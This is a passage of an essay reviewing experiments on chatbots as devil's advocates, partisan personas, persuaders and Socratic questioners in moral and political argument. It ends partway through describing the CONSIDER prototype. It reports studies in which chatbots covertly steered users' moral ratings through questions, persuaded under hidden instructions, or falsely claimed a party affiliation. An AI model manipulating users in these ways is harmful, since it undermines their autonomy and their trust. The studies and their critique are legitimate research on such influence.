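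Han and Martelaro cite an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate helped teams make better risk predictions under some conditions. Unlike moral positions, predictions turn out right or wrong. In their own experiment, 45 design students redesigned a city website for reporting problems such as potholes, a task without a correct answer. A chatbot that raised objections on behalf of residents and city staff made students reconsider their proposals more than unaided reflection did. So did written guidance on thinking through the same conflicts, although students with the chatbot generated and discarded more ideas.

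A team's devil's advocate also has an advantage over a private chatbot, because everyone in the meeting hears the objection and can discuss it with the others.

### Who argues against whom

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 527 Democrats and Republicans were assigned to argue either for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. For 469 of them, the chatbot GPT-5.1 took the other side, so it opposed people who argued for their own view and defended the real opinions of people who argued against it. The other 58 wrote an essay for or against their own view, without a chatbot.

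Participants imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party. The chatbot opened with a provocative remark, and the two then argued about up to three aspects of the issue, typically for about 16 minutes. The chatbot tried to win in the debate version, while in the discussion version it looked for common ground without necessarily giving way. Two weeks later, those who returned did the same task on a new issue.

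Zhu and colleagues had predicted that arguing against oneself would reduce polarization more, as it had in classroom debates. Instead, polarization fell more among people whose own views the chatbot opposed. The difference was 0.21 standard deviations for affective polarization and 0.20 for positions on the issue. The affective measure compared how favourably people judged those who agreed and those who disagreed with them on the issue, instead of using the usual thermometer ratings of political parties.

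This table compares each kind of dialogue with the matching essay task, except in the last row, which compares the two tones.

| | Person defends own view, chatbot opposes it | Person attacks own view, chatbot defends it |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | Fell more than with the essay (*d* = 0.33, *p* = 0.058) | No clear difference (*d* = 0.08, *p* = 0.681) |
| Position on the issue | Moved further toward the other side (*d* = 0.43, *p* = 0.017) | No clear difference |
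| Understanding of the other side, straight afterwards | Higher (*d* = 0.74) | Lower (*d* = 0.53) |
| Effect of a collaborative tone on affective polarization | No clear difference | Fell more than in a debate (*d* = 0.26) |

When Zhu and colleagues pooled all the chatbot conditions, the chatbots did no better than the essays at reducing affective polarization. This result is weak evidence about a devil's-advocate mode, because it averages chatbots that opposed people's views with chatbots that defended them. The comparisons with essays are also imprecise, since the two essay tasks had only 58 participants between them. And because writing an essay involves no exchange with anyone, the experiment can't show whether an AI opponent works better than a human one.

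The right-hand column is relevant to sycophantic assistants. People who argued the opposing case while a fluent chatbot defended their real opinion ended up understanding the other side less well than people who argued that case alone in an essay. Zhu and colleagues suspect that hearing the chatbot support their opinion discouraged them from reconsidering it. If they are right, an assistant that agrees with its user may undo some of the benefit of the user's own efforts to be fair.

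Arguing against one's own view may have had a delayed benefit. Between the two sessions, people who did this with the chatbot scored 0.58 points higher on a scale of how readily they take other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive after people forget their reason for dismissing it. But they had not planned this analysis in advance, and the comparison group included only ten essay writers. Also, 17.3 percent of those assigned to argue against their own view never did so, which suggests that many users would find this version hard to follow.

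In one result that counts against the opposing chatbot, support for democratic norms fell among people who argued with it, compared with people who wrote an essay defending their own view (*d* = 0.35). I would not give this decline much weight, because 44 percent of all starting scores were at the maximum and could only stay the same or fall. Zhu and colleagues also tested many outcomes without adjusting for how many they tested, and the people who argued with the chatbot showed no significant change in support over the study as a whole.

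The benefits were narrow. People's positions on three other issues did not change, and by the second session their hostility toward opponents had returned to its earlier level. But the second session measured hostility toward opponents on a new issue, so the drop in hostility toward opponents on the first issue may have lasted longer.

### Blunt and receptive opponents

Zhu and colleagues found that tone made little difference when people defended their own views, but Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, found that it mattered a good deal. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, a chatbot argued against whichever of four views each person held most strongly. One version was blunt. A receptive version acknowledged the person's points and hedged its own, and its fullest form also asked questions to show that it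 was listening. A control group chatted about firefighters.

Both kinds of opponent made people's positions less extreme than the firefighter chat did, by nearly the same amount (*d* = 0.28 for the blunt version and 0.27 for the receptive version with questions). People who met the receptive version became warmer toward those who disagreed with them than people who met the blunt version did, by 0.55 standard deviations on the thermometer. They were also somewhat more willing to talk with a human opponent (*d* = 0.29) and much more willing to chat with the same bot again (*d* = 1.35).

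The two studies may disagree because their adversarial chatbots differed. Hruschka and Appel told theirs to avoid phrases that signal openness. Zhu's was persistent, but it used softeners such as "No offense, but" and ended by commenting on the merits of the person's arguments. So a chatbot can probably argue to win without making people dislike their opponents, if it shows some respect for what the person says.

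Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, also found that tone and argument have separate effects. In their experiment with 616 people in the UK, most participants spoke aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Chatbots told to hold one of these positions moved opinions toward it. Nearly all the chatbots flattered people, and the flattery affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes of opinion. The researchers did not vary the flattery deliberately, and few conversations lacked it, so this is weak evidence that flattery does not persuade.

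However, the chatbots moved people further toward the feminist position than away from it, and a chatbot with no assigned position also moved people toward it. In a devil's-advocate mode, such a model would move critics of feminism more than its supporters, even if its instructions treated both groups alike. Companies could test for this by measuring how far the mode moves people who start on each side. This bias differs from the kinds that OpenAI and Anthropic measure by grading the text of a model's answers.

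### Chatbots that claim a party

Because a chatbot can claim to belong to any political party, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used one to vary a speaker's party separately from the speaker's opinion in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each choose a political issue, explain their view and discuss it with GPT-4.1 for up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke as a member of either the participant's party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

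The table shows results relative to a chatbot that belonged to the person's party and agreed with them. The warmth gap is in thermometer points, and the other two measures use five-point scales.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth between parties | Satisfaction with the conversation | Willingness to discuss politics with the chatbot's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
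| Other party, agrees | −5.29 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The largest improvement came from a chatbot that claimed to belong to the other party and agreed with the user. It reduced the average gap, which was 47.5 points before the conversation, by 5.29 points, mostly because users felt warmer toward the other party. This is close to the average reduction of 5.4 in *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), the meta-analysis by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood. But the chatbot didn't argue the other side. A Democrat who learns that a Republican shares her opinion on tariffs may like Republicans more without hearing any argument against that opinion.

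The dissenting chatbot from the user's own party did supply opposing arguments. Its effect came mainly from people feeling colder toward their own party, and it appeared only on topics other than the economy, the topic people chose most often. The effect of the other party's disagreeing chatbot disappeared when Kim and colleagues included only people who had correctly identified its position. None of the chatbots made people's own positions more or less extreme.

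Kim and colleagues surveyed people again at least four weeks later, and 82 percent responded. The only effect on polarization that remained was that people who had met the dissenter from their own party saw themselves as further from that party on the issue.

When a chatbot disagreed with users, their willingness to discuss politics with the party it represented fell by only 0.23 points if that was their own party and 0.19 if it was the other party. Satisfaction fell more, by 0.80 and 0.43 points. These figures compare chatbots from the same party, which is fairer than comparing across parties because many people would rather talk to their own party anyway. The much lower willingness in the table after meeting a chatbot from the other party may partly reflect that preference.

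A commercial assistant that claimed a party affiliation would deceive its users. Kim and colleagues present their chatbot as a research tool and don't recommend such an assistant.

### Arguing toward the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether a chatbot could move people's views on US support for Ukraine toward the middle. In December 2024, 811 Americans gave their opinion on a seven-point scale and then talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. Hidden instructions told the chatbot to persuade them to choose the midpoint, keeping support at its current level. It had one set of arguments for people who wanted more support and another for people who wanted less.

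Most people didn't change their answer. But on average, the chatbot brought people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than a control chatbot did, and the gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15 percent. About 29 days later, Walter invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated study. Of these, 70.1 percent took part, and the effect was still statistically significant.

This is the best evidence that a short conversation with an opposing chatbot can have a lasting effect, in this case on people's positions. The chatbot did not make people feel warmer toward opponents or think that opponents shared their moral values. It did make them say they could better understand someone with the opposite opinion, which is closer to what people need for a shared moral argument. Kim and colleagues found almost the reverse, a brief change in feelings and no change in positions. Perhaps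 people remember a new fact about Ukraine, but a month of political news outweighs the effect of one pleasant conversation on their feelings.

People enjoyed and trusted Walter's persuasive chatbot less than the control chatbot. Walter calls the control neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions. The study therefore compares a chatbot that challenges people with one that validates them, which is close to the choice companies face. The validating chatbot did not widen the gap between liberals and conservatives during the six-minute conversations, so the difference between the persuasive and control groups came mainly from people whose views the persuasive chatbot changed.

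Treating the midpoint as the goal is also a problem, because keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level is itself a policy that a person can have good reasons to reject. A devil's advocate that presents the opposing case and leaves the conclusion to the user avoids this problem.

In August 2025, Walter compared a similar chatbot with human persuaders and a plain list of arguments, this time on immigration. The human persuaders could earn a $1 bonus for moving their partner toward the middle. The three methods did not differ significantly in how close people ended up to the midpoint. The study had no untreated group, and Walter again excluded people who started at the midpoint, so some of the movement may be the same statistical artefact as in the study by Eder and colleagues.

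People enjoyed the chatbot most, but the list has an advantage for building common ground. Everyone who read it saw the same ten arguments, five for each side, while the typical AI conversation included only four of them. If a fixed text changes minds about as well as a conversation, an assistant could show everyone the same list first and then discuss whichever arguments the user wants to explore.

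### Meeting a chatbot before meeting a person

A devil's-advocate mode would do more for public argument if it helped people talk to each other. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 83 students. Each spent a few minutes with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, discussing whether economic growth helps the environment. The chatbot either always opposed the student, always supported them or gave arguments on both sides. The students then discussed the same question online with another person. They didn't know that this person worked for the researchers and followed a script, disagreeing at first and then moving gradually toward consensus.

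The opposing chatbot led 59 percent of its users to change their stated position, compared with 31 percent for the balanced chatbot and 33 percent for the supportive one. Only the difference from the balanced chatbot was statistically significant. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, so the figure includes people who merely became less certain.

Song and colleagues analysed exchanges from the participants' conversation with a person. Participants expressed agreement in 31 percent of these exchanges after using the opposing chatbot, 39 percent after the balanced one and 49 percent after the supportive one. Open disagreement was about equally rare in all three groups. The opposing chatbot's users paid more attention to the quality of the other person's reasoning, while the supportive chatbot's users more often mentioned friendliness.

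Song and colleagues describe a trade-off between opening people's minds and keeping the experience pleasant, since people trusted the opposing chatbot less. The percentages for agreement are shaky because they come from 502 exchanges by 83 people, and a few agreeable participants could shift them. It is also unclear whether more agreement is better. Someone who says "good point" to a scripted stranger may have been persuaded or may just be polite, and someone who has practised answering objections has less reason to give in quickly. A useful follow-up would pair two real participants who disagree and test whether each can state the other's argument afterwards.

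### On by default or behind a button

In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) proposed adding a "devil's advocate button" to every social media post. Pressing it could bring up existing posts or articles with another view, generate an AI response, or notify volunteers willing to argue the point. Users and volunteers would rate each other's conduct, and disrespectful people would lose access to part of the feature.

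Cheng and colleagues describe the button as a simple way out of an echo chamber. In Nguyen's terms, it is better suited to an epistemic bubble, because members of an echo chamber distrust outsiders and have little reason to press it. The three versions would also affect common ground differently. Other readers could see a volunteer's reply if it appeared under the post, but if an AI wrote a separate response for each user, everyone who pressed the button might see a different argument.

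The button is only a proposal, and none of the chatbot experiments above offered one, so there is no record of how often people would press it or who they would be. The evidence on how many people would use it is indirect. In Levy's Facebook experiment, about half of the people accepted free news subscriptions. Political chatbots may attract fewer users. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy*, a Yale-led team concluded that their influence is greatly limited because it is hard to get large numbers of people to use them.

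Making the mode a default would reach more people but could drive some away. Suppose that reading an opposing argument shrinks a person's warmth gap by 5 points. If 4 percent of users would press a button to see one, the average improvement is 0.2 points. If the assistant instead shows the argument to everyone and half of them read it, the average is 2.5 points. Now suppose some users leave for a flattering assistant that widens their gap by 5 points. The default still does better than the button until about 31 percent of users leave. These numbers are invented, but designers would need to know how many people leave and what they use instead, as well as how well the arguments work.

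The experiments can't supply those numbers, because they recruited people through paid work.

| Study | Payment | What people returned for | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | $24 an hour | A second conversation or essay after two weeks | 66% |
| Kim and colleagues | Paid survey platform | A survey after at least four weeks | 82% |
| Walter | Paid survey platform | A survey after about 29 days | 70% |
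| Hruschka and Appel | Paid survey platform | No follow-up | – |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Paid survey platform | No follow-up | – |
| Song and colleagues | $12 an hour | No follow-up | – |

Only Zhu and colleagues asked people to argue with a chatbot a second time. A third of their participants didn't complete the second session despite the high pay, and women and Republicans were more likely to drop out. People leave paid studies for many reasons, so this doesn't show that they disliked the chatbot. But an optional mode for such arguments would have to attract people without paying them and compete with the agreeable assistants that many people prefer. Kim and colleagues doubt that partisans with entrenched beliefs about the other side would seek out these conversations on their own.

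## Socratic assistants that question the user

An assistant that argues against its user must take a side, at least for the length of the conversation. A Socratic assistant avoids this by only asking questions. The philosophers who proposed such assistants mainly wanted to make individuals better at moral reasoning. It's less clear whether this would also give people more in common.

### Why ask questions instead of giving verdicts

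*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes a Socratic assistant as an alternative to two other kinds of moral machine. In what the paper calls exhaustive enhancement, the machine makes people's moral decisions and people obey. In auxiliary enhancement, the machine works out an answer from the user's own values, and the user decides whether to accept it. For example, users might rank a list of values and receive the recommendation that best fits their ranking, or choose an adviser with ready-made principles, such as one that Catholic experts have designed for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know how to apply the teaching.

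Lara and Deckers object that users of an auxiliary adviser, a kind of personalized assistant, can follow its advice without understanding how it relates to their values, so they might reason no better than before if it stopped working. The adviser also treats those values as fixed, and people who consider it reliable have little reason to question their values. Lara and Deckers doubt that people who chose different systems would move any closer to agreement.

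People seem willing to accept a moral verdict without reasons. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. When ChatGPT argued for pushing, 70 percent said it was right to push, compared with 27 percent when it argued against. When ChatGPT gave its advice without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent, not significantly different from those with an argument. Advice from an unnamed "moral advisor" produced much the same pattern.

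### How a Socratic conversation works

Lara and Deckers propose an assistant that starts without a built-in ranking of values. The user suggests an answer, the assistant examines it, and the user makes the final decision. Lara and Deckers compare the assistant's role to a midwife's, as Socrates did with his own. The assistant would check factual claims, point out ambiguous words and errors in logic, and mention where a judgment departs from common sense or the main ethical theories. It would also monitor the user's body and surroundings to warn against deciding while tired or hungry, and advise on how to carry out a decision.

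Suppose Ana tells such an assistant that the law should permit assisted dying because people have a right to decide about their own lives. The conversation might go through five steps:

1. Clarify the claim. The assistant asks whether she means everyone or only people with a terminal illness. Ana says she was thinking of the terminally ill.
2. Ask for reasons. It asks why the right to decide should include help from a doctor. She answers that a dying person may be too weak to act alone.
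3. Test consistency. It reminds her that she also wants doctors to protect patients in a mental health crisis from themselves, and asks how this fits with a right to decide. She says that a crisis usually passes.
4. Raise a case that strains the principle. It describes a healthy man who has calmly wanted to die for years. Ana doesn't think a doctor should help him, and realizes that her view depends on more than choice.
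5. Leave the decision to her. It asks how she would now state her view. She says that the law should permit assisted dying only for people who are already dying and whose wish is lasting. The assistant doesn't say whether she is right.

The assistant never argues against Ana, but its choice of cases affects what she concludes. If the fourth step had described a dying patient in pain that no drug could relieve, she might have finished more confident in her original principle.

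The wording of questions can also steer users. Some of Lara and Deckers' sample questions are really corrections, such as "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" Another is whether the user knows that a value is uncommon. That question could be a useful warning, but it could also have discouraged an early opponent of slavery.

Even a demand for consistency isn't entirely neutral. If a user appeals to everyone's happiness in one case and to respect for persons in another, Lara and Deckers want the assistant to ask for a higher criterion that reconciles them. Someone who thinks that happiness and respect both matter, and that no higher criterion ranks them, would face pressure to give up a reasonable position.

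### Moral authorities and inspiration machines

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) support the Socratic design by distinguishing two ways of learning from others. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she relies on his authority. If he points at the window and she looks, she learns it for herself. An authority machine gives moral advice for users to accept, while an "inspiration machine" prompts them to work out the answer. Landes and colleagues argue that only inspiration machines reliably produce understanding, which people can apply to new cases.

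An inspiration machine doesn't have to be a moral expert. A colleague's running joke about bad statistics can lead a researcher to find a real mistake, even if the colleague knew nothing about the mistake. But users do have to consider the machine's output worth thinking about, without treating it as the answer. Landes and colleagues recognize that asking questions doesn't ensure this, since asking a diner "are you sure?" about ordering steak can amount to a moral judgment. A statement can also inspire if the user treats it as something to examine.

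They also draw on the philosopher Iskra Fileva's argument that people owe it to their community to do their own moral reasoning. People who merely defer to an authority benefit from others' thinking without contributing any, and leave the community less able to notice when the authority is wrong. This argument is a reason to value the Socratic design for the community's sake as well as the user's.

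Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, objects to personalization on different grounds, arguing that a personalized moral adviser would extrapolate conservatively from commitments the user already has. She was responding to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who had stressed that deciding what to do is a personal matter. His point could be taken as a reason to personalize moral advisers. According to Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, Leuenberger prefers a generalist adviser that exposes users to competing viewpoints.

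A man who has always put family loyalty first might ask an assistant whether to report his brother's fraud. If the assistant has learned from his past choices, it will probably suggest keeping quiet. If he has recently begun to doubt that loyalty should come first, those choices will show little sign of it, and the advice will reflect his earlier values.

This objection also applies to a Socratic assistant that only checks whether a user's beliefs are consistent. Ana's beliefs could be consistent even if she had never thought about pressure on vulnerable patients. The assistant has to bring in considerations from outside the user's beliefs, and someone has to decide which ones.

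*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) defends personalized advisers if they reason with the user. Such an adviser would confront users with gaps between the values they state, the values they aspire to and how they behave. Memory would help, since an assistant that remembers a user praising honesty can ask about a lie the user told last week.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) builds on Leuenberger but concludes that personalized and generalist advisers both have fundamental limitations, because moral values don't form a neat system. If he is right, a contradiction between two of Ana's values may be a real conflict that she has to live with, and an assistant that treats every contradiction as an error will mislead her.

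### A comparison of personas without human users

*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2026) compared a Socratic persona with three others: a Guardian Angel that comforts, a Rational Counselor that weighs costs and principles, and a Virtue Exemplar that combines all three approaches. Five models played each of the four personas in six scenarios, such as whether to report a company's fraud, and gave three replies in each, for a sample of 360 replies. No human users took part. A scripted user asked for help, raised a difficulty, and finally asked what the chatbot would choose in the user's place.

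Coders rated the replies from 1 to 7 on support for autonomy, help with thinking, recognition of emotions, value neutrality, constructive challenge and relationship building. The study's Helper Suitability Index is the average of these six ratings. It therefore measures how well the text fits the researchers' idea of good help, not whether anyone reasoned better afterwards. Wu and colleagues then penalized uneven performance:

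balance = 1 − (standard deviation of the six ratings ÷ their average)

final score = average × balance

Multiplying this out shows that the final score is simply the average minus the standard deviation. The standard deviations in this table follow from the published scores:

| Persona | Average of six ratings | Standard deviation | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.95 | 1.35 | 4.60 |
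| Guardian Angel | 5.92 | 1.05 | 4.86 |
| Virtue Exemplar | 5.64 | 0.28 | 5.36 |
| Rational Counselor | 4.02 | 0.90 | 3.13 |

The Socratic persona had the highest average because it did very well on autonomy, help with thinking and neutrality, though it was weak on emotions. This result is unsurprising because the persona was instructed to refuse to give direct answers and to ask probing questions, while the rating scale's top marks were for returning the decision to the user, and the scale mentioned Socratic questioning by name. The Virtue Exemplar was balanced partly because it was instructed to combine the other styles.

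The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, the Socratic persona would win, and subtracting only a quarter of the standard deviation would put the Guardian Angel first. One researcher coded about 80 percent of the material alone. The transcripts weren't labeled by persona, but a reply made up of probing questions is easy to recognize.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the Socratic persona was better at eliciting reflection in existential dilemmas. Their experiment can't support this, because no users took part in it. They recommend using the Virtue Exemplar by default and switching to Socratic questions when users ask to explore their values. Like the devil's-advocate button, the Socratic questions would then mostly reach people who already want to be challenged.

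### Questions that steer

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating a misdeed, participants spent five minutes either discussing it with one chatbot or talking with another about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They then rated the misdeed again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

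The moral chatbot's instructions described it as an empathetic dialogue coach with a neutral position. It had to restate the event without judging it, ask for the reasons behind the person's rating, offer a comparison, and end each turn with a question. These steps are close to what Lara and Deckers had in mind, but the chatbot also had to shift the person's rating without revealing that aim. If the first rating was above 5, it had to lower the rating by bringing up matters such as the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure of the situation. If the first rating was below 5, it had to raise the rating by bringing up foreseeable harm or irreversible consequences. It had to present these points through questions and comparisons.

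Ratings moved in the intended directions. Among the 26 people in the analysis of stricter judgments, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the chat and was 4.67 two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average for all 47 people who returned fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. People found the steering chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the influence, but it is only indirect evidence.

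The immediate changes are more convincing than the lasting ones. The chatbot always pushed toward the midpoint, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. When participants had chatted only about neutral topics, their high ratings didn't change significantly right afterwards but had fallen by the follow-up. Some of the later leniency might therefore have appeared without any steering.

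The experiment also can't separate the effect of steering from the effect of thinking about a misdeed for five minutes, because the comparison conversations were about something else. A third group whose chatbot asked open questions without a hidden direction would have shown the effect of a genuine Socratic assistant.

Still, the design shows that an assistant can have an agenda while following a Socratic format. Someone reading one of these conversations would see polite, relevant questions. The bias would be easier to find by comparing conversations, because the assistant would have asked people who judged a manager harshly about different things than people who judged the same manager leniently.

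### Chatbots that follow one moral theory

Teng's chatbot changed direction depending on the user. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two chatbots that each kept to one moral theory with everyone. One followed deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, and the other followed utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone.

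In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a large benefit, so deontology and utilitarianism disagree about it. In the other half, the benefit is too small to justify the harm under either theory. Lyu and colleagues could compare answers to the two sets to score each person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately.

| Inclination | Chatbot's theory | Before | After the chats | Two weeks later |
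|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontology | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarianism | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Deontology | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarianism | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The two groups started out nearly identical. After the chats, they differed by 0.90 on deontological inclination and 0.94 on utilitarian inclination, and two weeks later they still differed by 0.52 and 0.77. The plan to let people choose advisers with different principles could therefore push similar people apart. If everyone used the same chatbot, their views would probably shift in the same direction, but its designer would have a great deal of influence over public morality.

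People judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers without changing their general outlook. A second experiment with 274 Americans addressed this weakness by asking about 11 proposed policies after the dilemmas. The deontological chatbot increased deontological inclination, which predicted less agreement with ten of the policies, including abortion rights, firearm restrictions and compulsory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who focus on moral rules become reluctant to endorse a change that might break one. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. The policy results are weaker evidence than the dilemma results because they are statistical estimates of the chatbots' influence through people's measured inclinations, rather than direct differences between groups.

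### Does separate questioning bring people closer?

Lara and Deckers think that being critical of one's own values is essential for "rapprochement" between people with different positions. It might help, but consistency doesn't guarantee it. Suppose Ana's main principle is personal choice, and Ben's is that nobody may deliberately end a life. Before any questioning, both hold some views that their principles don't easily explain. The table shows what could happen if each of them resolves this by applying their principle more strictly:

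| Should the law permit it? | Ana before | Ben before | Ana after | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off a ventilator at the patient's request | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Assisted dying for a terminally ill patient | yes | no | yes | no |
| Assisted dying for a healthy adult | no | no | yes | no |

Ana and Ben began by disagreeing about one of the three cases and now disagree about all of them, although each is more consistent. They could also have become consistent by qualifying their principles. Ana could have limited personal choice to people who are already dying, as she did in the earlier conversation, and Ben could have accepted that patients can refuse treatment. They would then still disagree about one case, but each would better understand the limits of their own principle. Both outcomes are logically consistent, and an assistant that questions Ana and Ben separately could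 lead them to either.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues argue that advisers which improve one person's reasoning aren't enough for the most divisive moral disagreements. Such advisers address poor reasoning, but people can reason well from incompatible values. Questioning might reveal where Ana and Ben differ without helping either of them see why the other's values are attractive. A chatbot that states the opposing case could explain this, as could hearing from one's opponents, which Mill recommended.

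The experiments provide only indirect evidence. Teng's steering moved strict and lenient judges toward the same midpoint, while Lyu's chatbots moved similar people apart. In both, the chatbot's programmed aim determined the direction. Neither study measured whether people came to share more reasons, and neither tested a chatbot that questioned people without steering them. A suitable experiment would involve having people with opposing views talk separately to such a chatbot, then comparing their positions and counting how many of each other's reasons they could state. A control group could think about the question alone.

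Designers could also make the questioning less private by having a Socratic assistant put the same hard cases to everyone who asks about a topic and adapt only its follow-up questions. Lara and Deckers describe an early teaching program built around one such case, that of Dax Cowart, a badly burned accident victim who wanted doctors to stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother, and the program repeatedly asked whether the doctors should let him die. People could reach different conclusions and still have the same case and testimony to discuss.

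### Would people keep answering?

None of these experiments shows whether people would choose to return to a questioning assistant. Teng's follow-up was a three-minute questionnaire without a chatbot. Lyu and colleagues lost 34 of their 160 paid recruits over three sessions, but only one session involved a chatbot, so the dropout rate reveals little about how people felt about the conversations.

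Landes and colleagues expect users' motivation to be a problem. Thinking through moral questions is tiring, and having one's inconsistencies exposed can be uncomfortable or even infuriating, while accepting a verdict is easy. They add that people generally expect assistants to simplify their lives. Lara and Deckers suggest building trust by giving the assistant a personality and language similar to the user's. That might keep more people talking to it, but a company that adjusted the assistant to please each user could easily end up making its questions gentler too.

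Some evidence on gentle questioning is encouraging. Teng's participants liked the moral chatbot about as much as the neutral one, and the PRISM participants who wanted an AI to reflect their values cared more about signs of curiosity than other participants did. But a question that shows interest in someone's opinion is much more pleasant than one that exposes a contradiction in it.

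## The CONSIDER prototype and opposing moral arguments

A Socratic assistant that questions Ana about assisted dying won't tell her why Ben opposes it. In May 2026, a team at the University of Oxford described CONSIDER, a prototype chatbot meant to fill this gap. It presents an opposing moral position for the user to argue with and doesn't try to bring the two sides together.

### Disagreements that better reasoning may not settle

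Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built CONSIDER for radical moral disagreement, such as disputes about abortion, ending a patient's life, infant circumcision and vaccine mandates. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) use the term in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*.

The views in these disputes collide because a society needs a single policy. The law either permits assisted dying or forbids it, and passing no new law leaves the old rule in force. The disagreement persists even when everyone means well and has plenty of time, so an assistant that aims for agreement will usually fail. People tie their positions to their identity and may take an objection as a personal attack. Each side may try to keep the other's views out of public debate, which makes it risky to ask an opponent what they think. The two sides distrust each other's evidence, so adding citations may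 not help.

Most of these features come in degrees and can change over time. The subject may not have to be important. Lyreskog and colleagues mention the war in *Gulliver's Travels* over which end of an egg to break, and think it plausible that a dispute is radical if the people in it experience it as radical. A fixed list of sensitive topics would therefore miss some cases. A rule about religious dress in schools might cause mild disagreement in one town and deep division in another.

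Hohnen-Ford and colleagues argue that these disputes often have no principled middle ground. This is easy to overstate, because someone who thinks that a fetus gains moral status as it develops has a principled reason to support allowing abortion up to a certain week, as many countries do. But someone who believes that a fetus is a person from conception has no reason to aim for the midpoint of a survey scale, and neither does someone who believes that the decision belongs to the woman alone.

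### Mill's three reasons for hearing an opponent

CONSIDER's goal is value clarification, which means helping users understand their own moral commitments and where these conflict with an opponent's. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues take their justification from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which gives three reasons to engage with opposing views:

1. The opponent may be right. If Ben is right that the law should never permit assisted dying, Ana can only find out by taking his view seriously.
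2. The opponent may be partly right. Ben may be wrong about the law but right that some patients would feel pressure to die. Ana could then support legalization with stronger safeguards.
3. Even if the opponent is entirely wrong, answering him shows Ana why she holds her view. Otherwise it may become what Mill called a dead dogma, a belief that people repeat out of habit.

None of these benefits requires Ana and Ben to reach a position between their own. In the first case Ana moves all the way to Ben's position, in the second she barely moves, and in the third she stays where she is or becomes more confident. A survey that measures success by movement toward the centre would give the wrong result for at least the third case, and probably the first.

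Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them and will defend them in earnest. CONSIDER can't meet this condition because it uses a language model playing a role on instruction. How well the model substitutes for real opponents depends on how closely its arguments match theirs.

### How a session works

The prototype runs in a web browser and divides the work among several AI agents, all based on Meta's Llama 3 model. A session has five stages. The example uses assisted dying, on the assumption that it is on the list of topics.

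1. Choosing a topic. The user picks from a prepared list, which includes immigration, abortion and war, and then narrows the topic to something concrete, because abstract questions can make a disagreement feel unreal. Ana chooses whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die.
2. Stating a view. An agent asks what the user believes, which values or reasons support the belief, and how strongly the user holds it. It asks about anything vague and writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects. Ana's summary says that she strongly supports legalization because dying people should control how their lives end.
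3. Creating the opponent. A separate agent uses the summary to write a profile of someone who would reject it. The profile contains core values, commitments that the opponent won't give up, specific claims, and the main reason for rejecting the user's position. Ana's opponent might hold that doctors must never intend a patient's death, and that legalization would teach sick people to see themselves as burdens.
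4. Arguing. Another agent receives the summary and the profile and argues from the opposing position. It also repeats the user's reasoning back, asks clarifying questions, and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or values. Whether legalization puts pressure on disabled patients is partly a factual question. Whether a doctor may intend a death when there is no pressure at all is a question of values.
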